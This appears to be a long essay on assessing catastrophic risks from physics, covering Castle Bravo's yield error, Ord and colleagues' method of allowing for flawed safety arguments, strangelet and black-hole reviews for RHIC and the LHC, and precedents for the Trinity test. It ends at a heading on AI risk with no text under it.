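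Nielsen raises a more basic difficulty. The vulnerable world hypothesis covers all possible future technologies, so nobody can test it in the usual way. Even a devastating invention would not prove that devastation had been nearly inevitable. Physicists can test individual candidates for Type-0, as they did with ignition, but the next one might still be dangerous however many they clear. Nielsen thinks experience can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and that surprises such as fire and nuclear weapons should make people cautious.

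### Whether any real technology has met the definition

No known technology has caused a disaster that meets Bostrom's threshold, and even the worst man-made disasters fall short of it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* gives the Mongol conquests as one of the closest cases. They may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, but those deaths were also deliberate.

Some real inventions have had hidden dangers on a smaller scale. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, for pest control, created a strain of mousepox that killed every infected animal, and half of the vaccinated mice as well. The virus does not affect humans, so it was not a Type-0 discovery, but the case shows how one might happen.

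Chlorofluorocarbons probably came closer to fitting Bostrom's definition than the Trinity test did. Manufacturers introduced these gases around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and chemists did not realize until the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. Because nobody knew of the danger, even a well-coordinated world would have used them. But the damage built up slowly enough for governments to agree in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase them out. Devastation was therefore not the default outcome, although it might have been if the gases had acted faster or chemists had noticed later.

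Bostrom's claim that humanity has been lucky is harder to assess, and Ćirković remarks that luck is difficult to prove. A Type-0 disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so anyone looking back will find that none has happened. But Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of the population, and survivors of a disaster that size would have recorded it. The lack of any such record is some evidence that hidden devastation short of extinction has been rare among past inventions. However, Bostrom thinks the risk is most likely to be significant when a technology creates conditions that have never existed before. Few inventions have done that, and the long safety record of others, such as ploughs and steam engines, is weak evidence about the ones that do.

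## Castle Bravo and the chance that a safety calculation is wrong

Bostrom's Castle Bravissimo takes its name from Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess was a yield of 6 megatons of TNT, within a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, nearly double the top of the range, and the explosion remains the largest American nuclear explosion. Writers on catastrophic risk often compare the yield prediction with the ignition calculation, because physicists at Los Alamos worked on both and got the yield badly wrong.

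### The lithium story and its correction

Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. Deuterium fuses much more readily with tritium than with itself, but tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and is hard to make. The lithium lets the bomb make its own tritium as it explodes. When a neutron strikes the isotope lithium-6, the nucleus splits into tritium and an alpha particle:

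$$^{6}\mathrm{Li} + n \rightarrow {}^{4}\mathrm{He} + {}^{3}\mathrm{H} + 4.8\ \mathrm{MeV}$$

The tritium fuses with deuterium and releases a neutron of about 14 MeV, which can strike more lithium. But only 40 per cent of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes. The rest was lithium-7, and in the usual account the designers treated it as inert. A fast enough neutron can split that isotope too:

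$$^{7}\mathrm{Li} + n \rightarrow {}^{4}\mathrm{He} + {}^{3}\mathrm{H} + n - 2.5\ \mathrm{MeV}$$

This reaction absorbs energy, so slow neutrons cannot cause it. It still produces tritium, and it leaves a free neutron that can produce more tritium from lithium-6.

The designers had little data on the lithium-7 reaction, because physicists had few sources of neutrons above 5 MeV until the 1950s. One of the first papers to measure it was published on the day of the test. Its estimate, which covered only one of the ways lithium-7 can produce tritium, was about a seventh of the modern cross-section. By July 1954 Los Alamos had a value close to the modern one, mostly from measurements that already existed. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, think physicists knew enough about lithium-7 by 1954 to expect the reaction.

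The yield of a bomb of this kind does not grow in proportion to the lithium that takes part, and much of its energy comes from fission in its uranium casing. People believed that the rest of the lithium reacting explained the extra yield because, if 40 per cent of the lithium gave 6 megatons, all of it would give 15, which is what the bomb produced.

Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, say that the lithium-7 explanation is false. When they simulated the bomb with the laboratory's modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. They asked Livermore for an independent check, and its codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect a fault elsewhere in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations of state, which describe how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature. Few documents survive from the time, and they doubt that anyone will ever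 fully know the reason. Their simulations are in an internal laboratory report that outsiders can't check, but agreement between two laboratories using separate codes is better evidence than a story repeated for decades. Nielsen (2026) still gives lithium-7 as the cause in *Which Future?*.

The correction makes Bravo a more troubling example. If Bates and Chadwick are right, nobody knows which part of the prediction failed, whereas in the usual account physicists missed one reaction and learned to include it.

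### What fell on the islands

The bomb exploded seven feet above an artificial island on the reef. Its fireball grew to more than three miles across and threw up some ten million tons of pulverized coral, coated with radioactive fission products. *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the debris falling as odorless, tasteless white flakes over roughly 7,000 square miles.

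The fallout irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Nielsen says that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed and that many died, though the exact number is disputed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the public outcry was one of the causes of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

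The mistaken yield was only partly to blame for the fallout, since a 6-megaton explosion on the same reef would also have thrown up radioactive coral. In *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) treat a shift in the winds separately from the effects of the yield.

LA-602 also didn't consider that neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which spreads worldwide. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14 naturally, but the tests added more, and its half-life of about 5,700 years means that much of it will remain for thousands of years. Plants absorb it, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that some of it remains in people's bodies. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had asked only whether a fusion reaction could spread, and they could answer that question correctly without predicting this change to the air.

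### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

A safety argument can fail because it contains a mistake or because it leaves something out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for both. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the argument for safety is sound. $\neg A$ then means that the argument is flawed, and the probability of catastrophe is

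$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

A safety report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning holds. Suppose it puts this at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and gives it another one in a thousand:

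$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The risk is now just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Even a proof that the catastrophe is impossible, which Bethe believed he had, would only set $P(X \mid A)$ to zero, and a reader who allows for a flaw would still be left with a risk of one in a million.

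Doubt about an argument can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly go any lower. For moderate risks, the correction is too small to matter. It might change 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to court cases about dangerous experiments. It quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who called a prediction of low risk "meaningless" if the uncertainties in its assumptions are much greater. Her claim is too strong. In the example, a reader with no safety argument might put the risk at one in a thousand. The report lowers that estimate a thousandfold, to one in a million, although it cannot lower it to one in a billion.

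### How often published work is wrong

To show that one in a thousand is a reasonable chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields:

| What researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers in the MEDLINE database | Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 |
| The same, if every journal received the scrutiny of the leading ones | An estimated 1 to 10 in 1,000 would be retracted |
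| Drug doses in hospitals | About 1 to 2 per cent wrong |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11 per cent wrong, mostly through rounding and copying |
| Spreadsheets in practical use | Errors in about 88 per cent |

None of these figures comes from nuclear physics, and Ord and colleagues allow that the hard sciences may err less. Retraction counts also leave out unnoticed flaws and include some cases of fraud, while most of the errors in the last two rows would not reverse a conclusion. The table therefore supports the view that serious flaws are more common than one in a million, but it cannot show how likely a particular argument is to have one.

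A better estimate needs a closer look at where the argument might fail. Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to one case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation works out what the model implies. If $T$, $M$ and $C$ mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, the chance that all three hold is

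$$P(T, M, C) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's theory of gravity can pass although it is not exactly true.

Theory, calculation and model have each failed before. Theory failed in the nineteenth century, when Lord Kelvin calculated from the earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age, partly because nobody yet knew of radioactivity. Calculation failed in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues chose Castle Bravo as their example of a failed model and gave the lithium-7 explanation. That explanation is probably wrong, though Bravo may still be an example of a failed model if the fault lay in the equations of state.

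### Where the ignition argument could have failed

The theory was the most secure part of the ignition argument. It relied on the conservation of energy, the electrical repulsion between nuclei and the radiation from deflected electrons. Hawkins, the project's historian, counted the electrical, or Coulomb, forces "among the best understood phenomena of modern physics". Physicists understood the forces inside the nucleus much less well, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller avoided most of this difficulty by assuming that every contact between nuclei caused fusion.

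The model was less secure because it used an unmeasured cross-section and assumed that a reaction would spread by heat, as a simple wave. Pessimistic inputs allowed for error only in the cross-section. Ord and colleagues warn that in any safety estimate, choosing the most extreme values that fit the data is not enough, because the theory or the model may itself be wrong.

The curve of electron temperatures in LA-602 was plotted wrongly, so the report's argument was strictly speaking flawed, although its conclusion held. Anyone who uses the formula has to decide whether such harmless errors count as flaws. If they do, flaws are common but very unlikely to lead to disaster. Counting only errors that overturn the conclusion makes flaws rarer and each one more dangerous. Multiplying the frequency of all errors by the danger of those that overturn the conclusion would exaggerate the risk.

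Whether a mistake overturns the conclusion also depends on the margin. The Bravo designers were wrong by a factor of 2.5. An error of that size in the dangerous direction would have reduced LA-602's minimum safety factor from 1.6 to 0.64, and air would have had an ignition point. The separate argument about volume had a margin of more than a million for the Trinity bomb, so it would still have held.

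For the Trinity test to ignite the atmosphere, both arguments had to fail. Suppose each had a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be one in 10,000. But the arguments came from the same few people, and both assumed that fusion would spread by heat. If $c$ is the chance of a shared flaw that defeats both, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that each fails for reasons of its own, then

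$$P(\text{both fail}) = c + (1 - c)\,p_1 p_2$$

With $c$ at one in a thousand, the result is about 0.0011, and the shared flaw accounts for nine tenths of it. A third argument with the same assumption would hardly have helped. An example of a shared flaw is McNally's chain reaction, which would spread from particle to particle through cold air. Livermore tested it in the 1970s and so reduced the largest term.

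Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team assesses it objectively. The wartime project made a limited check of this kind in 1942, when Bethe challenged Teller's reasoning. But everyone known to have checked the argument before Trinity was working on the bomb, and Breit's group reviewed it years later.

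### One right and one wrong

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, first author of *Probing the Improbable*, uses Castle Bravo to judge how reliable the physicists were. He writes that, of the two major thermonuclear calculations made at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, "they got one right and one wrong". They were right about the atmosphere and wrong about lithium-7. Ord concludes that people with this record were not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, but he does not conclude that the chance of ignition was 50 per cent.

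The comparison came up in the comments on a 2020 review of *The Precipice* on the Bayesian Investor blog. A reader remembered a declassified 1943 study that had found a safety margin of about ten million. This was probably LA-602, since the 1943 report is unpublished, and the margin sounds like the one for the volume of air. The reader asked how wrong the lithium estimate had been, and the reviewer answered that the bomb had produced 2.5 times the expected energy. The reader also asked whether anyone now understood in detail why the old prediction had failed, and judging by Bates and Chadwick, nobody does.

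The size of the error matters, because being off by a factor of 2.5 is little evidence about whether a margin of ten million could fail. The count of one right calculation and one wrong is also weak evidence. It is statistically compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent, and Bravo is in the sample because it went wrong.

It is doubtful that the lithium case belongs in the sample. Bates and Chadwick show that physicists were discussing lithium-6 as a fuel in 1942, but did not recognize until much later that fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7. The failed 1954 prediction was about the yield of a particular bomb, whose design nobody had thought of in 1942. Even in the usual account, the lithium-7 did not ignite. Neutrons from other reactions broke it up, so Bravo could not refute a claim that lithium-7 cannot sustain its own reaction.

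The large thermonuclear mistake that the Berkeley theorists actually made that summer was to think deuterium would ignite easily. Replacing the lithium error with this one still leaves one calculation right and one wrong, but it changes the lesson, because the same bias towards overestimating how easily fusion starts would have led them to a false alarm about the air, not to false reassurance.

Bravo supports a more limited criticism. Its designers gave a range as well as a best guess, and the yield was far outside that range. Experts in a hard science, with a great deal at stake, were much too confident in the range they gave. Their error is a good reason to distrust a safety factor of 1.6, but a much weaker reason to distrust a margin of a million.

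### The number nobody can measure

The formula needs a value for $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Critics can fairly call any such value arbitrary, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. In their example, with the chance of a flaw held at one in a thousand, it decides almost everything:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
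|---|---|
| One in ten | One in 10,000 |
| One in a thousand | One in a million |
| One in a million | Two in a billion |
| One in a billion | One in a billion |

Someone who takes the report's figure at face value has in effect chosen the last row, which assumes that catastrophe would be just as unlikely if the whole argument were wrong. That assumption is as much a guess as the others and needs its own defence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that decisions about risk often have to use rough and disputed probabilities. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and people who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do.

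Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper, *Probing the Improbable*. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and that readers should simply trust safety reports, the overall estimate is $0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6}$, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues argue that the method would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they reason, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. Atmospheric ignition is different because Teller had named a fuel, a reaction and a source of heat, and leaving the bomb unexploded carried no comparable danger.

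If the chance of a serious flaw was one in a thousand, Compton's limit of three in a million required $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the chance of ignition given such a flaw, to be below three in a thousand. A physicist in 1945 could have defended that without relying on the details of the calculation, because the project had learned by then that even deuterium was hard to ignite, and nitrogen nuclei repel each other far more strongly. With the same chance of a flaw, Kent's peacetime standard of about $10^{-15}$ a year would require the chance of ignition given a flaw to be below one in a trillion, and no one could defend a number that small by general judgement.

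## Strangelets, colliders and the argument that nature has already run the experiment

Physicists who run particle colliders face a public that expects almost perfect safety. They have relied on a kind of argument that LA-602 does not use, namely that cosmic rays (fast nuclei from space) have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without any disaster.

LA-602 works out how a reaction in air would have to run and finds that it cannot. The collider physicists relied instead on precedent, arguing that similar collisions had already happened in nature without causing a disaster. An argument from precedent covers even processes that nobody has thought of, but only if the natural events were close enough to the planned ones, which was surprisingly hard to establish for strangelets.

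### When a strangelet would be dangerous

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier, and particles that contain it usually decay within about a nanosecond. But two identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so packing many up and down quarks together forces some of them into high-energy states. Adding strange quarks makes more low-energy states available. The physicists A. R. Bodmer, in 1971, and Edward Witten, in 1984, therefore suggested that matter with many strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of such matter is called a strangelet. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into strangelets by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change into strange quarks at once.

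Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, a collision must be able to make such a lump, and its preferred charge must be negative.

A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an odd, heavy atom. The Coulomb barrier would keep other nuclei away from it, just as it keeps nitrogen nuclei apart in air. Jaffe and colleagues calculated a fusion rate of about $10^{-200{,}000}$ per second for a strangelet with six positive charges surrounded by hydrogen at room temperature. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb it. The absorbed nucleus would make the strangelet positive for a while, but it could then capture electrons, become negative again and absorb another nucleus.

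Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, followed this growth further. At 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet would sink to the centre of the earth. At five times that mass, it would be larger than an atom, and the sign of its charge would no longer matter. It would end as a ball with the mass of the earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

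An up quark has a charge of $+\tfrac{2}{3}$, while down and strange quarks have $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ each. If a strangelet contains $3A$ quarks, of which $s$ are strange and the rest are half up and half down, its charge is

$$Z = \frac{A - s}{2}$$

A strangelet has a negative charge only if more than a third of its quarks are strange. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks and so require more energy, which should keep their share below a third and make the charge positive. However, up and down quarks repel each other more strongly than they repel strange quarks. If this repulsion were strong enough, it would raise the share of strange quarks and make the charge negative, but it would also tend to push the strangelet apart. Most calculations therefore find a positive charge.

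*Properties of Exotic Matter for Heavy Ion Searches* predicts that small, long-lived strangelets would be highly negative, and *Charge, strangeness and radius of strangelets* (2007) also allows for negative ones. Madsen (2000), in *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged*, found a limit to the growth of even these. Strange quarks avoid the surface of a lump, which removes negative charge from it. For one plausible strength of the force between quarks, every stable strangelet with $A$ between 100 and $10^{18}$ would be positive, even if strange matter in bulk were negative, so a small negative strangelet would stop growing when it reached this range. Madsen used a simplified model that becomes unreliable when the force is strong, but the surface effect should appear in any reasonable model.

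In 2026 djbinder, who found the error in LA-602's curve, estimated a 5 per cent chance that strange matter is more stable than nuclei. djbinder thought that strangelets which were both stable and not positively charged, the dangerous kind, were much less likely, partly because they would have visible effects in the sky if they were common. The disaster might also be slow, since djbinder estimated that a neutral strangelet at the centre of the earth would grow for about 6 million years before it produced more heat than the earth itself, and for 400 million years before its heat was comparable to the heat from sunlight.

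### The Brookhaven review

In March 1999 *Scientific American* described the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start. A reader asked whether it might create a black hole. Wong recounts in *The Safety of Strangelets* that the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that possibility in the magazine but mentioned strangelets, and that this set off a wave of newspaper stories. The laboratory's director then commissioned a review from four physicists, including Wilczek.

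Most of their case is an argument from mechanism. RHIC would smash gold nuclei together and create matter at more than a trillion degrees, while a strangelet is cold and loosely bound, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. They also estimated the odds. In earlier experiments, each further proton or neutron that stuck to a growing lump made the lump about 50 times rarer, and they assumed another factor of 5 for each strange quark. A strangelet with $A = 20$ and a charge of $-1$ needs 22 strange quarks. Starting from a pair of particles, which nearly every collision produces, the chance is

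$$0.02^{18} \times 0.2^{22} \approx 10^{-46}$$

RHIC was to make about $2 \times 10^{11}$ gold collisions in ten years, so the chance of one such strangelet in that time would be about $2 \times 10^{-35}$. This estimate assumes that the strangelet forms the way ordinary nuclei do. Anyone who doubted that assumption would want evidence that did not depend on the theory.

### The cosmic-ray argument and its gaps

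The argument from the Moon has five premises:

1. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei such as iron, and they strike iron on the Moon, which has no air to shield it.
2. Many of them arrive with at least the energy of the collider.
3. In 5 billion years this has produced some $2 \times 10^{22}$ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy, a hundred billion times as many as RHIC would make between gold nuclei.
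4. A dangerous strangelet from any of them would have come to rest in the lunar soil and consumed the Moon.
5. The Moon is still there.

The weakest premise is that the strangelet would have come to rest. RHIC's beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet could emerge almost motionless. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever forms flies on at nearly the speed of light. Dar and colleagues pointed out that further collisions would probably smash such a strangelet before it stopped. They estimated that only strangelets slower than a tenth of the speed of light had a fair chance of surviving.

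Iron is also not gold. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that one lunar strangelet in a million survives slowing down, and obtained these limits on the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's ten years:

| Collisions on the Moon that count as a precedent | Limit on the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the lower energy of an older accelerator | 1 in 50 billion |
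| Gold on iron, at the lower energy | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit |

The more closely the natural collisions resemble the experiment, the weaker the limit they place on the risk. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the strongest limit because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies, but that choice relies on theory, which the evidence from natural collisions was meant to replace.

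Dar and colleagues instead considered the head-on collisions that sometimes occur between cosmic rays in space, which resemble those in a collider. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas formed a new star, which they would then destroy in something like a supernova. Supernovae are rare enough to limit the risk from RHIC to 1 in 50 million over ten years. This argument has a different gap, because it does not cover strangelets that decay before they reach a star. One that decayed after a second, for example, could still come to rest in the collider's shielding and start to grow there.

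A strangelet could escape both arguments only if it had an unusual lifetime and also either moved at an unusual speed or required gold nuclei to form. Jaffe and colleagues found such combinations contrived but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

Playing devil's advocate, Kent (2000) pointed out more gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. A strangelet in space would mostly meet hydrogen, which might make it harmless, while the metal of a collider might not. More generally, Kent argued that all these limits rely on some theory, so nobody should trust a limit of 1 in 50 million without being at least that sure of the assumptions. Kent also worried that a spacecraft might carry a positively charged strangelet into the Sun, where heat and pressure could overcome its charge. djbinder has since calculated that the strangelet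 would do nothing there.

### How small a risk is small enough

The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, Jaffe and colleagues removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* complains that the American government had already approved the experiments by then, partly on the basis of the first version.

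In a note of 2015, Kent guessed how the physicists had gone wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that RHIC causes a catastrophe. On the assumptions behind the limit of 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have survived with probability

$$P = e^{-10{,}000\,q}$$

If catastrophe were certain ($q$ = 1), the probability of the Moon surviving would be $e^{-10{,}000}$, so its survival effectively rules that out. But if $q$ were 1 in 10,000, the probability would be $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent, and the Moon's survival would hardly be surprising.

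Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk of destroying the earth is 1 in 500 million per year, which allows for one expected destruction over that period.

With 6 billion people at risk, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance amounts to 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". As Kent agreed, these figures are upper limits and the real risk may be zero. But a limit can reassure people by itself only if a risk that high would be acceptable.

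Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, considered accepting any risk smaller than that of a giant asteroid impact, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that natural deaths do not entitle a factory to kill even a comparatively small number of people. Kent would tighten the peacetime standard from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-22}$ a year to account for future generations, which is far below any limit that evidence from the Moon or supernovae could establish.

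### Why survival is weak evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, found a more basic problem with arguments from survival. Even if catastrophes sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, everyone alive would live in a region that had escaped.

The Moon is too close to Earth to avoid this problem. If it had turned into strange matter and released 5 MeV for each proton and neutron, Earth would have received about $2 \times 10^{33}$ joules, roughly ten times the energy needed to blow the planet apart. People could not have existed to observe the result.

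Tegmark and Bostrom therefore turned to objects whose destruction observers on Earth would have survived. A planet that had collapsed into strange matter would still pull on its neighbours gravitationally, and astronomers find no such object among the planets from Mercury to Neptune. They also see planets around other stars, and many stars more than 10 billion years old.

Observing distant objects does not help rule out vacuum decay, another fear about colliders. Empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent collision might then start a change that destroyed everything in its path. The change would spread at the speed of light, so no one could see it coming. Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would trigger it below $2 \times 10^{-36}$, because some $10^{47}$ similar collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. But this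 estimate treats our survival as evidence, even though we could not have observed any other outcome.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the earth instead. If catastrophes destroy regions of space at random, once in an average time $\tau$, the share of observers on planets that formed at time $t$ after the Big Bang is proportional to

$$f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $f(t)$ is the rate at which habitable planets form. A small $\tau$ would mean that nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. The earth formed late, after 9.1 billion years, which implies with 99.9 per cent confidence that $\tau$ is more than 1.1 billion years. They assumed that natural collisions are at least a thousand times as likely as accelerators to cause a disaster, and concluded that accelerators add a risk of at most $10^{-12}$ a year.

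Kent argued in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a strangelet can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. Planets would then have the same chance of surviving to a given age whenever they formed, so the earth's late formation would not be evidence about the risk. This is right about strangelets, for which the old stars are better evidence anyway. The argument is weaker for vacuum decay, because planets could never have formed in space that had already decayed. Kent also made two other objections, which both seem sound. The factor of a thousand shrinks to ten on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, and a risk of $10^{-12}$ is not reassuring when the disaster would kill everyone.

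### CERN and the black holes

In 2008 CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had already struck the earth, equivalent to running the complete LHC programme about 100,000 times. Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division.

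By then RHIC had produced reassuring data that narrowed two gaps in the argument about the Moon, but physicists had obtained the data by running the experiment whose safety was in question. Collisions of copper, which is close to iron, produced particles in the pattern that the same furnace model predicts for gold. The particles also had at least as wide a spread of speeds as the argument assumed.

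Black holes had become harder to dismiss. The Brookhaven review had calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions was too weak to form one by 22 powers of ten. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that accelerators could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances. Physicists still expected a microscopic black hole to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this.

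*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examined what would happen if microscopic black holes did not evaporate as Hawking predicted. Speed was again a problem for the comparison with nature, because cosmic rays would produce fast black holes, while some from the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth to capture. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is evidence that charged black holes are safe, because those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside them, but not that neutral ones are, because those would have passed straight through.

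Giddings and Mangano filled this gap by combining a calculation of how black holes would grow with evidence from existing stars. The growth rate depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength. If this is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole in the earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. But astronomers see such stars that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at any distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, much as LA-602 exaggerates the danger at every doubtful step.

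They concluded that there was no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues, who included Mangano, restated this as the stronger claim that there was "no conceivable danger". The comparison also covers only a limited range of energies, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to repeat the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

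### Inquiry and reassurance

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared LA-602 with the Brookhaven review in a blog post of 19 June 2008, which MinibearRex (2012) reposted for discussion. Yudkowsky thought that LA-602 was written out of curiosity about the answer, and the Brookhaven review as public relations. In his view, asking such a question in public now threatens the funding of a whole field, so a frank assessment might have to be secret and written only for other scientists. One reader, whose comment appears in *History is always for someone and for some purpose*, doubted that secrecy explained the difference in style.

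The physics in the reviews holds up well. Critics found no error that made a disaster likely, and the revised Brookhaven review states its gaps.

Yudkowsky's criticism fits the first version much better, because that version called a weak limit comfortable, a description that stood until an outsider objected. But the contrast makes LA-602 look better than it should, since its abstract also says "impossible". LA-602 was written after the Trinity test, when no one still had to be persuaded that the first bomb was safe, and its secrecy kept outsiders like Kent from checking it.

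### Precedents for a bomb in 1945

Bethe and the authors of LA-602 argued from mechanism. Hawkins, in the official history of the project, added something closer to a precedent, that the general stability of matter in the observable universe spoke against a runaway reaction. Several natural events might have supported this:

| Natural event | What it shares with a bomb in air | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
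| Lightning | It heats air, many times a second | It reaches about 30,000 degrees, and a bomb heats the air around it to a million |
| Large meteor impacts | They can release far more energy than any bomb | The nuclei move too slowly to fuse |
| The centre of the Sun | It is hotter than the air around a bomb | Gravity confines the gas, and the heat escapes slowly |
| Cosmic rays in air | They strike nitrogen with more than enough energy to react | They heat only thin tracks |

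Meteor impacts are not a precedent for the Trinity test, however much energy they release, because each nucleus carries so little of it. A nitrogen nucleus moving at 20 kilometres per second, a typical impact speed, has about 30 electronvolts of kinetic energy, roughly 1/300,000 of the Coulomb barrier between two such nuclei.

Stars are an awkward precedent because they sustain nuclear reactions. Hawkins expected exploding stars to help answer the question, and reported a general belief that their energy came from gravity. Astronomers now attribute one class of supernova to runaway fusion in white dwarfs of carbon and oxygen, nitrogen's neighbours in the periodic table. Matter is therefore not stable everywhere in the universe, and whether it is stable in thin, unconfined air again depends on the physical mechanism.

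Cosmic rays come closest. Physicists had known of them since 1912, and they had been hitting nitrogen for as long as the earth had had an atmosphere. They are a true precedent for a chain reaction that jumps from particle to particle through cold air, the kind that McNally later proposed. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection applies here too, since burning air would have left no one to ask, but Saturn's moon Titan also has a thick nitrogen atmosphere, and it has not burned either. (Nobody knew that in 1945.)

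None of these events had ever heated a large volume of air to a million degrees. The physicists feared a reaction that spreads by heat, and they had only the argument from mechanism against it until the Trinity test provided a precedent.

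## Accident, structural risk or a class of its own

The Trinity test had no close natural precedent, so it was the first trial of what the physicists feared. If it had ignited the atmosphere, the disaster would have been hard to classify as either an accident or a structural risk. Nobody would have intended it, but the bomb would have worked, and the war had helped to push its builders into testing it. The classification matters because people sort risks by cause to decide who should prevent them.

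### How analysts sort the risks of AI

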